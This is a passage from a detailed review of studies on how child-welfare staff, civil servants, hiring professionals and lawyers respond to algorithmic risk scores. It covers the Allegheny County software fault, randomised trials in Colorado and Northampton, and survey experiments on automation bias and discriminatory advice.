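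De-Arteaga and colleagues give two possible reasons why the tool could have raised the screen-in rate for reports that mostly lacked its strongest warning. The scores staff saw for most of these reports were still fairly high, and working with the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. Greater attention to family history would be an effect of the tool, but not deference to a score.

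Other changes may have contributed. In the original paper, the researchers credited the tool with the rise partly because they saw no change in county policy at the time, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe several changes that accompanied the tool. For example, the county had required a home visit before staff could close a report about any household with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. According to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), screeners had collected information and offered their views while supervisors decided, but with the new tool they began making recommendations for supervisors to approve or change. Screening decisions had been steady from 2015 to mid-2016, which makes a gradual trend an unlikely explanation, but the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from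 the effects of changes introduced with it.

The revision is less reassuring about reports that wrongly received the mandatory label, of which there were only 41. The odds that staff would screen one in were about 2.4 times the odds for correctly scored reports with the same recalculated score. Once investigated, the mislabeled reports also seemed less likely to lead to services. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this as only a hint of automation bias because the difference in screen-ins did not meet the strict significance threshold they had chosen.

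The original 57% had looked like evidence that staff corrected for mistaken labels, because it was below the 66% for all reports with the label. Staff may have partly followed the label and partly corrected for it, investigating more of these families than they otherwise would have, though a smaller share than when the label was correct. A rate of 57% among only 41 reports has a margin of error of about 15 points. If the original figure came from a similarly small group, chance could explain why it was below 66%.

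### Reading the file and judging the caller

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons why staff could avoid many of the tool's errors. Staff could still open the databases, so a screener could find four earlier reports even when the software had counted none. Many had also learned the work before the tool existed and knew how to interpret the raw records. The second reason applies more to supervisors than to screeners, because supervisors made the decisions before the tool was introduced.

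The tool's lack of explanations may also have helped. If it had listed its inputs, a screener might have trusted the list and never opened the records, though someone might equally have noticed the false zeros.

Interviews support the idea that staff made their own judgements. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours with nine screeners and four supervisors when the tool had been in use for nearly five years. They watched staff take 32 calls and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions.

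Staff relied heavily on what the caller said and why the caller might be saying it. In one case, they attributed a high score to a father's record, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other immediate danger and overrode the tool. In another case, they investigated despite a low score because a relative who worried them was visiting the child, information the model did not have. They were also wary of high scores in custody disputes.

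These judgements can be wrong too. The county told staff little about how the model worked because it worried that they might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff formed their own theories by guessing scores before running the tool, or by running it with and without a particular relative. More children lowered the score, but some staff believed that every extra person on a report raised it. So a screener who dismissed a high score because "it's just a big family" might have been wrong to think that the family's size had raised it.

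In the second of two surveys by Hornby Zeller Associates, in spring 2017, 13 of 18 screeners (72%) said that scores occasionally seemed inaccurate. Two more said this happened a moderate amount of the time, and nobody said it never happened. Their doubts were justified, because the fault was affecting scores at the time. According to the counts in the 2022 revision, only about 22% of the reports after the launch showed exactly the right score. Most of the errors were small, which may be why most screeners noticed a problem only occasionally.

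When a score looked wrong, nine of the 18 told a supervisor, three went back to the records and one contacted the technology staff. Eleven of the 18 said they rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score. Most explained that they had already searched them. One said that "the score stands for what is pulled", apparently believing that it summarized the records and made further reading unnecessary. This was not true for most families during the fault.

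### Agreeing without trusting

Staff can also follow a score they don't believe. Several told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to override the tool too often. The county's analysts held monthly meetings about overrides of high-risk reports. Staff knew of no official limit on overrides, but they sensed that they had exceeded one in some months. A supervisor described helping screeners decide whether to investigate high-scoring families with no apparent safety concern, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

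The designers wanted the written justification for an override to make staff stop and think, and to give them a way to report bad scores. Staff found writing it tedious. When they reported scores that looked wrong, they often got no reply or an explanation of why the scores were right, and some gave up reporting them.

One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her switch her recommendation from closing a report to investigating it after she saw a high score. "I have to recommend it," she said, although the score was below the mandatory level. She seems to have switched because she thought the rules required it, whereas in the usual picture of automation bias the person believes the score is right.

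There was also pressure to close reports, because caseworkers sometimes complained about having to investigate ones that seemed trivial. The researchers saw a supervisor close a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. All four supervisors and some screeners said they used the score when they were unsure, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. If these accounts are accurate, deference is probably concentrated in ambiguous cases and on busy days, and an average over all reports would understate it in those conditions.

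### Has deference grown?

Cheng and Chouldechova looked at whether staff who had never worked without the tool relied on it more. They studied 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Sixteen newer screeners had started after the launch, and 49 temporary staff handled the remaining quarter of the work.

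Newer screeners' decisions tracked the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. After allowing for the details of the report, each extra point on the shown score was associated with a screen-in chance that was 1.1 percentage points higher for newer screeners and 0.8 points higher for senior ones. For otherwise similar reports with scores five points apart, the expected gap in screen-in rates would be about 5.5 percentage points for newer screeners and 4 for senior ones.

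Less senior screeners followed the score more closely, but they were no worse at avoiding the tool's errors. When the shown score was too low, both groups raised their screen-in rates by about the same amount, roughly 14 or 15 percentage points on reports without the mandatory label. The closer tracking may not reflect greater deference. Senior screeners investigated more families at every score, and supervisors said they sometimes gave senior screeners the more complex cases, where the facts of the call may matter more than the family's history.

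The office might get worse at catching wrong scores as senior staff leave. Only four of the nine screeners in the later interviews were sure that they had ever done the job without the tool. New staff had so far learned in an open office, where they could hear experienced colleagues discuss a score that looked wrong. Comparing newer and older staff who work side by side therefore can't show how well an office would catch errors if nobody there had worked without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to preserve senior staff's knowledge through training.

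Decisions moved closer to the score after the county fixed the fault. In reports about Black and white children from the faulty period, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of a screen-in. From February to December 2019, the rise was 1.9 percentage points. Staff may have begun to defer more, but agreement would have risen even if they paid the score no more attention, because a correct score better matches the records they read. The county had also introduced a new model in December 2018, just before the repair.

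Override rates would be a more direct sign, but the available figures are old. Supervisors overrode a quarter of mandatory screen-ins in the early period. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff closed 34% of reports with the mandatory label up to December 2017, and Cheng and Chouldechova found a rate of 37% among 1,494 such reports from December 2016 to July 2018. The rise may not be real, because the studies left out different kinds of reports. All of these figures predate the new model and its revised rules for high-risk families.

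Staff who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues after those changes said they disagreed with the tool less than before, because they had got used to it and because they no longer expected their objections to change anything.

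## How much do risk scores change decisions in other child-protection agencies?

The evidence from Allegheny County comes from before-and-after comparisons and a software fault, so it can't isolate the score's effect. Three other agencies have run randomised trials of their scores. A fourth could show its score to morning teams but not to afternoon ones, and one researcher has compared counties across the United States before and after they adopted such tools. Where researchers could compare decisions with scores, staff rarely followed the scores mechanically. The studies differ on how much the scores changed decisions, probably because the agencies showed them to different people, at different times and for different decisions.

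### Douglas County: a score at the end of the discussion

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a screening tool in a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre, at Auckland University of Technology, built the tool with the county. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who did not help build it, evaluated the trial.

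The county has teams of caseworkers review new reports together, and it randomly chose which teams could see the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. The score also cut the time per report by about 5%, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

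The trial could not show whether using scores made children safer. Grimon and Mills (2026), who ran a later trial elsewhere in Colorado, point out in *Better Together?* that the pandemic disrupted the earlier trial and left it too small to detect such an effect. The county had also randomised teams by the day instead of families, so one team might review a family's first report with a score and another might review the same family's next report without one. This makes it harder to compare what happened to the children later.

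Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of 41 meetings from soon after the launch, covering 207 reports, to see how teams used the score. Teams looked up the family's history, read the new report, discussed it and reached a view. Teams with access to the score then opened it and were supposed to weigh it before making a final decision. The whole process took about 12 minutes per report. The model used 460 variables drawn from child-welfare and benefit records, but nothing from the new report. A child who scored 20 had a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years, compared with less than 5% for a child who scored below 9.

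Teams moved on when the score matched their own judgment. Caseworkers remarked that a low score "sounds about right" or that their work was "done", and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score. Middling scores got little attention. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me" because it didn't help with a yes-or-no choice. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which might have made a 12 more informative, but the teams discussed only the score itself.

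When staff disagreed with a score, they looked for a fault in it. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, but it was 15. Someone checked that the family had little history, and the reply was "I'm gonna stick with 8." Another team closed a neglect report that had scored 19. A caseworker reasoned that nobody had described the boy as malnourished, that he had soap to wash with and that he had eventually made it home from school.

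Staff who dismissed a score mainly said that it relied too much on the past, gave too much weight to particular problems such as drinking, or left out the circumstances of the case. Some of these objections were sound. A child with a fresh injury and no earlier reports could get a very low score, because the model had no data on the injury. Others were guesses. Some staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this model did not use criminal records, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. A team can nearly always find a reason like these to dismiss a score, so finding one does not show that the score was wrong.

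Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might have been scratches, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was uncomfortable with closing it, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report. The scores influenced both decisions, but the teams went back to the facts rather than deferring to the scores.

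The switch fraction is higher than 2 out of 207, because only some of the reports had a score and the fraction counts only those where the team first disagreed with it. If half the reports had a score, and the team first disagreed with a fifth of those scores, two changes would give a switch fraction of about 10%.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between the scores and the teams' decisions. This is weak evidence of no link because there were so few reports. Within their margin of error, the odds of an investigation could be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The staff were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

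### Larimer County: different children, same scores

Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial and could follow the children afterwards. They do not name the county, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer County, Colorado. Over 17 months from November 2020, they randomised by household, so a family that was reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five, drawn from some 170 workers, heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the score if it was available and then talked until they all agreed. They did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

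Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records, which do not depend on what the child-protection agency decided. There were about 13 injury admissions per 100 children in the group with the score, 21% lower than the roughly 17 per 100 in the group without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. Their main measure, an index that averages six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the score, a difference that just met the threshold. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm on this index than children who did not.

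These results depend partly on choices the researchers made late. Before the trial began, its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, listed injury visits among the outcomes. The researchers added a detailed list of hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the linked records, and chose the combined index later. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results, though one was weaker. The researchers found no clear change in the number of later reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

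Teams with the score investigated about 30% of reports, the same share as teams without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. In both groups, the chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score. So if the score did protect children, it was not because staff followed it. Anyone who looked only at how often decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

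However, the teams did choose different children. Among children whose reports they closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. The agency had not investigated these families, so teams with the score were probably better at recognising which ones it could safely leave alone. This result also narrowly misses the 5% threshold. Among children the teams chose to investigate, caseworkers found injuries in about 11% when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The investigating caseworkers did not normally see the score, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder.

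An invented example shows how decisions can improve even when the link between scores and decisions doesn't change. Two children both score 18. The first has a long history, but the new report repeats an allegation that the county investigated three months ago. The second has a similar history, and his mother's new partner has just moved in. A team that picks one of them at random and a team that always picks the second child both investigate half of the children who score 18, but the team that picks the second child protects more children.

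Grimon and Mills have some evidence that the score affected discussions in this way. Notes from teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the team had talked for at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's past and let them concentrate on what had changed. They also note that 30% of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have done little for them.

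It is less clear whether the score itself mattered. A note saying "check this family's history" might have worked as well, but the trial did not test one. The researchers had planned to show some teams an explanation of the score and others an explanation with no score, but the county asked them to drop both versions. One result suggests that the score did matter. For 11% of the children in the score group, staff tried to open the score but found it temporarily unavailable, and those children fared about as well as the group without scores.

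The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. When staff didn't see the score, they were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The rates were similar when staff did see it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

### Would the score have done better alone?

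If the score predicts harm but staff do not follow it, an agency might consider requiring them to. The trial couldn't test this directly because state law requires investigations in some cases regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead took the group of children whose scores staff did not see and estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

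When this rule would have led to the same decision as the staff's, the researchers used the child's real outcome. For children whom staff investigated but who would not have been investigated under the rule, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the rule. Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped the children who would have been investigated only under the rule, so the researchers tried a range of values for this benefit, *R*. They changed each of these children's harm index from *y* to max(*y* − *R*, *H*), where *H* is the lowest possible harm, meaning no relevant hospital visits. If *R* is 0.5 and *H* is −0.3, an index of 0.8 falls to 0.3, but an index of 0 falls only to −0.3, since an investigation can't prevent hospital visits that never happened.

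Staff with the score did slightly better than the rule, unless the assumed benefit of an investigation was very large (above one standard deviation), when the two were about equal. The difference was always small enough to be due to chance, so the result doesn't justify the firm claim in the paper's abstract that combining staff and algorithm "would outperform algorithmic automation". But the rule had no clear advantage even under assumptions that favoured it, so there is little reason to think that letting it decide would have protected more children. The exercise can't show whether the rule would have beaten staff working without the score, because the assumptions guarantee that the rule looks at least as good as those staff.

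Grimon and Mills also considered whether a more realistic policy, a rule like Allegheny County's for high-risk reports, would have helped in Larimer. Among children who scored 20 but whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff had no score, but only 0.1 above average when they could see it. Requiring investigations of these children might therefore have prevented serious harm before the tool was introduced, but would have added much less once staff could see the score. This estimate is also imprecise because few children score 20.

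The rule would also have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than unaided staff did, and the researchers found no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm to those children. However, they tested only a crude rule based on a model with no data about the current allegation, and a better model might do better than the staff.

### Northampton County: supervisors who moved with the score

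The clearest change in decisions comes from a trial in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The trial gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

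The paper's abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so they are hard to compare with the results from Colorado. The fall in later reports suggests that the supervisors used the score well, but some of it may have occurred because children in foster care no longer live with the parents who had been reported. Placement may benefit a child who was in danger, but reports would fall in the same way if the child had been safe at home.

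If Northampton's model predicts foster placement, as the models in Allegheny and Colorado do, high scores would lead to more placements, which would make the scores look accurate. An agency that checked its model against later removals could end up measuring how much its supervisors had relied on the model's scores.

### Morning teams and afternoon teams

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score on 16 December 2021. For technical reasons, the county could display the score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. If similar reports reach both sessions, the afternoon teams provide a comparison group. The data include about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one child on one report, but the main estimates use only 6,845 of them.

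The researchers conclude that the score led teams to investigate low-risk reports less often, by about nine percentage points after adjusting for the supervisor, date and type of report. They found no similar change for high-risk reports. When teams did investigate low-risk families, they more often chose a less formal track that does not require a finding against anyone. The effects faded over time, even though staff consulted the score more often. Staff may have learned what they could from the score, or kept opening it without paying it much attention. The model may also have become less accurate.

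This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what one would expect if the score reduced investigations. Morning teams may always have investigated more. The paper's methods section describes the comparison needed to check this, between mornings and afternoons before the launch. But Haim and Vaithianathan say among the study's limitations that unreliable timestamps kept them from distinguishing the two sessions throughout the period and made that design impossible. Their estimates may therefore partly reflect differences between morning and afternoon work.

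A separate test in the same paper comes closer to measuring deference. The screen sorted scores into five colour-coded categories, from very low to very high risk. Families just below and just above a boundary have nearly the same predicted risk, so a sudden jump in investigations there probably comes from the display. Investigations did jump at the boundary between orange and red, where the highest category begins. At the boundary between the two lowest categories, they unexpectedly fell as the label became more serious, and the other two boundaries showed no effect. Some staff may have reacted to the red label itself, but only one of the four boundaries showed the expected jump, so chance could also explain it.

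Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a policy based on the score would have outperformed the staff, because the score predicted removals over the next two years better than the screening decisions did. But the designers trained the model to predict removals, while the staff had to judge whether a particular allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. When Grimon and Mills compared staff and score on hospital visits, which neither was meant to predict, the score had no clear advantage. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make investigation the default for high scores and require teams to give reasons for an override. Vaithianathan leads the group that builds these models, so she has a stake in that argument.

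### Are these separate tests?

Haim and Vaithianathan do not name their county either, but it is not Larimer. Staff in the Larimer trial were using their tool by November 2020, more than a year before the other county launched its own. Black children made up 3.6% of the children in the Larimer study and 17% in the other. The two counties are similar in other respects. Both are among the largest in their state, screen reports in teams, and used a model that predicts removal within two years and ranks children correctly about 76% of the time.

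The two studies therefore count as separate samples, but they test related tools. Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tools in Allegheny, Douglas and Larimer, and the model in the morning-and-afternoon study is nearly identical to Larimer's. Agreement among these studies provides little evidence about models from other developers.

The researchers' independence varies too. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski, Wildeman and Eiermann did not help build the Douglas County tool. Grimon and Mills did not build Larimer's tool, but the centre supplied the risk scores and the records of which group each family was in. Their trial is also part of a research programme that Vaithianathan co-leads, and their registry entry originally listed an investigator from her university, whom they had removed by September 2022. Of the three Colorado-style studies, only Haim and Vaithianathan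 has a developer among its authors. Baron and colleagues' abstract does not identify the developer of Northampton's tool.

### A national fall in confirmed cases

Wu's working paper *Routinized Deference* (2025), the most critical of these studies, uses national child-protection records from 2010 to 2023 to compare counties that adopted predictive screening tools with counties that did not. After adoption, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment (the substantiation rate) fell by about 15%, for example from 20 in every 100 to about 17. The number of investigations did not rise, and each one took about a week longer.

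Wu infers that overworked staff had begun to accept the algorithm's recommendations by default and to spend their time checking its output instead of analysing cases. This would have led them to investigate more of the wrong families and confirm fewer cases. The fall in confirmed cases appeared in reports from professionals such as teachers and doctors, which are usually more reliable, but not in reports from relatives or neighbours. Wu takes this as a sign that the tools had led staff to misclassify good reports.

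The data are consistent with this, but Wu did not observe any staff making decisions. Deference is only one of several things that could lower the rate. A county might send more families down an informal track, as the morning teams did, and so record fewer formal findings even if its staff judged every case well. A county that adopts a screening tool may also change its policies, managers or legal standards at about the same time. Longer investigations could mean that staff spend more time checking the tool's output, or that they now have harder cases.

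The Larimer trial also suggests otherwise, because investigators found injuries in a larger share of the children they visited when the screening team had seen the score. One careful county can't rule out a decline elsewhere, and a count of injuries is not the same as a substantiation rate. But if deference to scores generally led teams to choose the wrong families, the randomised trial in Larimer should have shown it, and it instead found signs that teams chose better.

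### Who sees the score, and when

Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from how each agency used its score.

| Study | Who saw the score | When they saw it | What the agency expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiermann and colleagues, Douglas | A team of caseworkers | After reaching a first view | Weigh it before the final decision |
| Grimon and Mills, Larimer | A team of about five | After hearing the allegation, before deciding | Consult it, but voluntarily |
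| Haim and Vaithianathan, unnamed county | A supervisor leading up to three caseworkers | During morning meetings | Treat it as additional information |
| Baron and colleagues, Northampton | Supervisors | When choosing cases for closer scrutiny | Use it with their own discretion |

Timing may explain some of the difference between Douglas and Larimer. Douglas teams opened the score after they had agreed on an answer, so acting on a conflicting score meant reopening the discussion while several more reports waited. Larimer teams saw the score while they were still deciding and could use it to choose what to discuss. But nobody has tested this explanation by varying the timing within one county, and the teams may have differed in other ways.

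The kind of decision probably matters more. A screening team judges whether a new allegation is serious enough to investigate, and the Colorado models have no data about that allegation. Even a perfectly calculated score of 19 might be irrelevant if the report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse. Northampton's supervisors were handling investigations, in which the agency decides whether a family needs services or a child needs a foster home. A forecast of long-term risk is more relevant to that choice, which may be why Northampton's decisions moved towards the score.

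None of the four agencies had a strong default like Allegheny's, so these trials are poor evidence about what would happen if an agency made investigation the default. A Colorado team could disagree with a score of 20 without writing a justification. Pressure can still arise without a formal rule, as when one Douglas team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score".

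### Useful influence and over-reliance

A score helps when it leads staff to make better decisions than they would have made without it. The best evidence of this comes from Larimer, where staff seem to have made better decisions without agreeing with the score any more often.

None of the five studies could measure over-reliance, because none had a software fault like Allegheny's to show which scores were wrong. In Northampton, a fall in later reports would suggest the score helped on average. Even so, a high score may have made an uncertain case look serious and led some supervisors to place a child in foster care who would have been safe at home.

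Over-reliance can also go unnoticed when the score doesn't change the decision. No team in the Douglas transcripts questioned a score that agreed with its own view, which suggests that this could happen. Staff in Douglas spent 5% less time on each report, which could mean that they spent less time searching for information or less time checking it.

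## Do experiments show officials and citizens over-relying on algorithmic advice?

In an experiment, unlike a field trial, researchers can write a case in which the evidence contradicts the advice and count how many people follow the advice anyway. They can also vary who gives the advice and whom it concerns. Such experiments show that advice influences people's decisions, even when the advice is discriminatory. They provide much weaker evidence that officials trust an algorithm more than they trust a person.

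### Three Dutch experiments

The closest tests of deference in government are three survey experiments from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) described the first two, with members of the public, in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*. They added a third, with civil servants, before journal publication in 2023.

Participants made decisions about the employment of school teachers after reading a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The second and third experiments also varied the teachers' ethnic background, so the unfavorable prediction sometimes concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped minority.

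| Experiment | Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No significant difference | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No significant difference | Yes, whoever gave the advice |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No significant difference | No significant difference |

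The samples were large enough to detect a large preference for the algorithm but not a small one. If half the participants in the first experiment saw each kind of advice, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about eight percentage points between the two groups. In the third experiment, the gap could be up to about five points.

The results also don't show that participants checked the advice properly. If 40% of one group followed the algorithm against the evidence and 40% of the other followed the expert, participants would have trusted the algorithm no more than the expert, but four in ten people in each group might still have over-relied on the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in the difference between the two groups. In Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, students who obeyed a false prompt showed automation bias whether or not they would have obeyed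 a human co-pilot. The Dutch comparison is more informative about an agency that replaces a consultant's opinion with a score than about one whose staff used to decide without a second opinion.

In the second experiment, participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance from a minority teacher. This selective adherence appeared with both the algorithm and the human expert, but the experiment can't establish that it was equally strong with both. If the researchers spread the 904 participants evenly over the four combinations of adviser and teacher ethnicity, the experiment could have missed even a ten-point difference in selective adherence between the two advisers.

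Some participants may have judged minority teachers more harshly even without advice, so their decisions would have matched the poor prediction without being influenced by it. The comparison can't separate this explanation from the influence of the prediction, because everyone in it received advice of some kind. Under either explanation, evidence in a minority teacher's favour protects him less than it would protect a colleague from the majority.

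### Why did the civil servants differ?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed the civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms, and that this explains why the third experiment showed no selective adherence.

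The experiments can't confirm this because the second tested the public before the scandal reached its height, and the third tested civil servants after it. A survey of the public after the scandal would have helped to separate the effect of the news from the effect of being a civil servant.

The results fit alertness to discrimination better than suspicion of algorithms. If the scandal had mainly made civil servants suspicious of algorithms, they should have followed the algorithm less often than the human expert, but they did not do so significantly. Alertness to discrimination would make them careful with a harsh prediction about a minority teacher whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

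Independent evidence also suggests that a reminder of bias can change choices. In a hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links groups with particular traits. Taking the test first could make participants 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status. A national scandal is a much stronger reminder than a short test, though its effect may fade as news coverage declines.

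Professional experience is another possible explanation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a set of forecasting experiments in which 70 national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 lay people did. The professionals heavily discounted any advice they received. If Dutch civil servants did the same, stereotypes would have had less chance to affect whether they followed the advice. But an experiment with managers and bankers, described below, suggests that professional experience doesn't reliably protect people from selective adherence.

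The civil servants may also have given the answers they knew would look fair. A survey can't show whether officials have stopped stereotyping or are only being careful while researchers are watching. The second experiment's result may also have been partly due to chance, in which case the third result needs no special explanation. Awareness of the scandal is a plausible explanation, but the third experiment is weak evidence that civil servants would avoid selective adherence in ordinary times.

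In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat later proposed repeating the earlier study while making some randomly chosen participants accountable for their decisions in advance. This could test whether the scandal worked by making officials expect scrutiny. If it did, the treatment should reduce selective adherence even among people the scandal never touched. Their conference abstract includes no results.

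### Advice that discriminates

Any bias in the Dutch experiments came from the participants, but other researchers have given people biased advice to see whether they would correct it.

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people in the United States took part in the hiring experiment, screening applicants for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, with simulated AI recommendations. Participants who saw no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The favoured group changed with the advice, so participants' own prejudice can't explain this result.

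The 90% figure comes from choices between equally qualified candidates, so participants gave up nothing in quality by choosing the one the AI recommended. Someone with no reason to prefer either candidate may use a recommendation to break the tie. A welfare official will often have reasons to disagree with a score, so she may follow it much less. But borderline cases occur, and if a biased score breaks every tie in the same direction, the result is discrimination even though each decision looks defensible. Participants were vulnerable to the advice even when they rated it as poor or unimportant, so asking staff whether they trust a tool may reveal little about its influence.

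*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that used professionals to test whether human oversight counteracts discrimination. The European Commission, whose Joint Research Centre ran the study, gives the sample as 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from.

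If each decision was a choice between two people, someone who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it about half the time, so that figure does not show heavy reliance. More importantly, the rate did not fall when the advice discriminated. This is understandable, since a person who handles one file at a time may see nothing wrong with any single recommendation. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the recommendations for many men with those for many women.

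The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). Participants more readily accepted suggestions that matched their own leanings, which brought some bias back. For example, if a fair system recommends 100 men and 100 women, and managers accept 60 of the men but only 50 of the women, they hire more men even though the system recommended equal numbers.

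In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have accepted discriminatory recommendations out of agreement rather than deference. Public officials have different duties, and many must give reasons for a refusal, so the results may not apply directly to them. The results still undermine the assumption that an experienced professional will notice discriminatory advice and reject it.

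### Lawyers shown a child's risk score

Only one of these experiments used a child-protection score. Trail (2024), in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, recruited about 250 people with experience of child-welfare or juvenile law. Most were practising lawyers, while only ten were judges and 13 were law students. They read stories about two boys, ten-year-old Jonas and five-year-old Carlos, and answered as if they were the judge. The stories were drawn from real Texas cases in which the parties disputed whether to remove the child.

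For each boy, participants first rated on a six-point scale whether he should enter state custody, go to a foster home or stay with his mother. Trail then showed them a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score and asked the same questions again. Among participants with similar first ratings, those who saw a high score gave second ratings about 0.6 to 0.9 of a point further towards removal than those who saw a low one. The first rating was still the best predictor of the second, and confidence hardly changed.

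Trail also concludes that even a medium score pushes lawyers towards removal. His comparison of medium scores with low ones doesn't establish this, because low scores may have reassured the lawyers while medium scores had no effect. That would resemble what Eiermann and colleagues found in Douglas County, where staff disregarded middling scores. Trail could have distinguished between these explanations by including a group that answered twice without seeing any score.

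Moving towards the score isn't necessarily over-reliance either. Trail told participants that the model was 90% accurate. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 50% chance that Jonas is in danger, and takes "90% accurate" to mean that the model is right for 90% of children in danger and 90% of safe children. A high score should then raise her estimate from 50% to 90%. A shift of less than one point on a six-point scale looks cautious by comparison.

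No existing child-welfare model that Trail discusses is that accurate. Allegheny's 76% is lower, and it measures only how well the model ranks one child against another. The experiment therefore shows how lawyers respond to a claim of high accuracy. The repeated questions also began "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which implied that the score should matter. The accuracy claim and this wording probably made the effect larger than it would be in a courtroom where the other side's lawyer could attack the model.

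### What officials say they do

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 children's services practitioners about three tools, one in the United States and two in Britain, and asked them to talk through their decisions on invented cases. She classed nine as combining the tool with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing", five as ignoring the tool, and one as deferring to it. Two people showed more than one pattern.

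Those who combined the two often used the tool as a reason to look at a case again. One said that a score of 20 on a case she had decided to close "makes me think again a little bit about it". Another thought that long experience had made her too tolerant of neglect and that the tool helped correct this. Those who ignored the tool tended to know little about how it worked. Several wrongly believed that it couldn't use case notes. One objected that it might not be "100% accurate every time", though no colleague is either.

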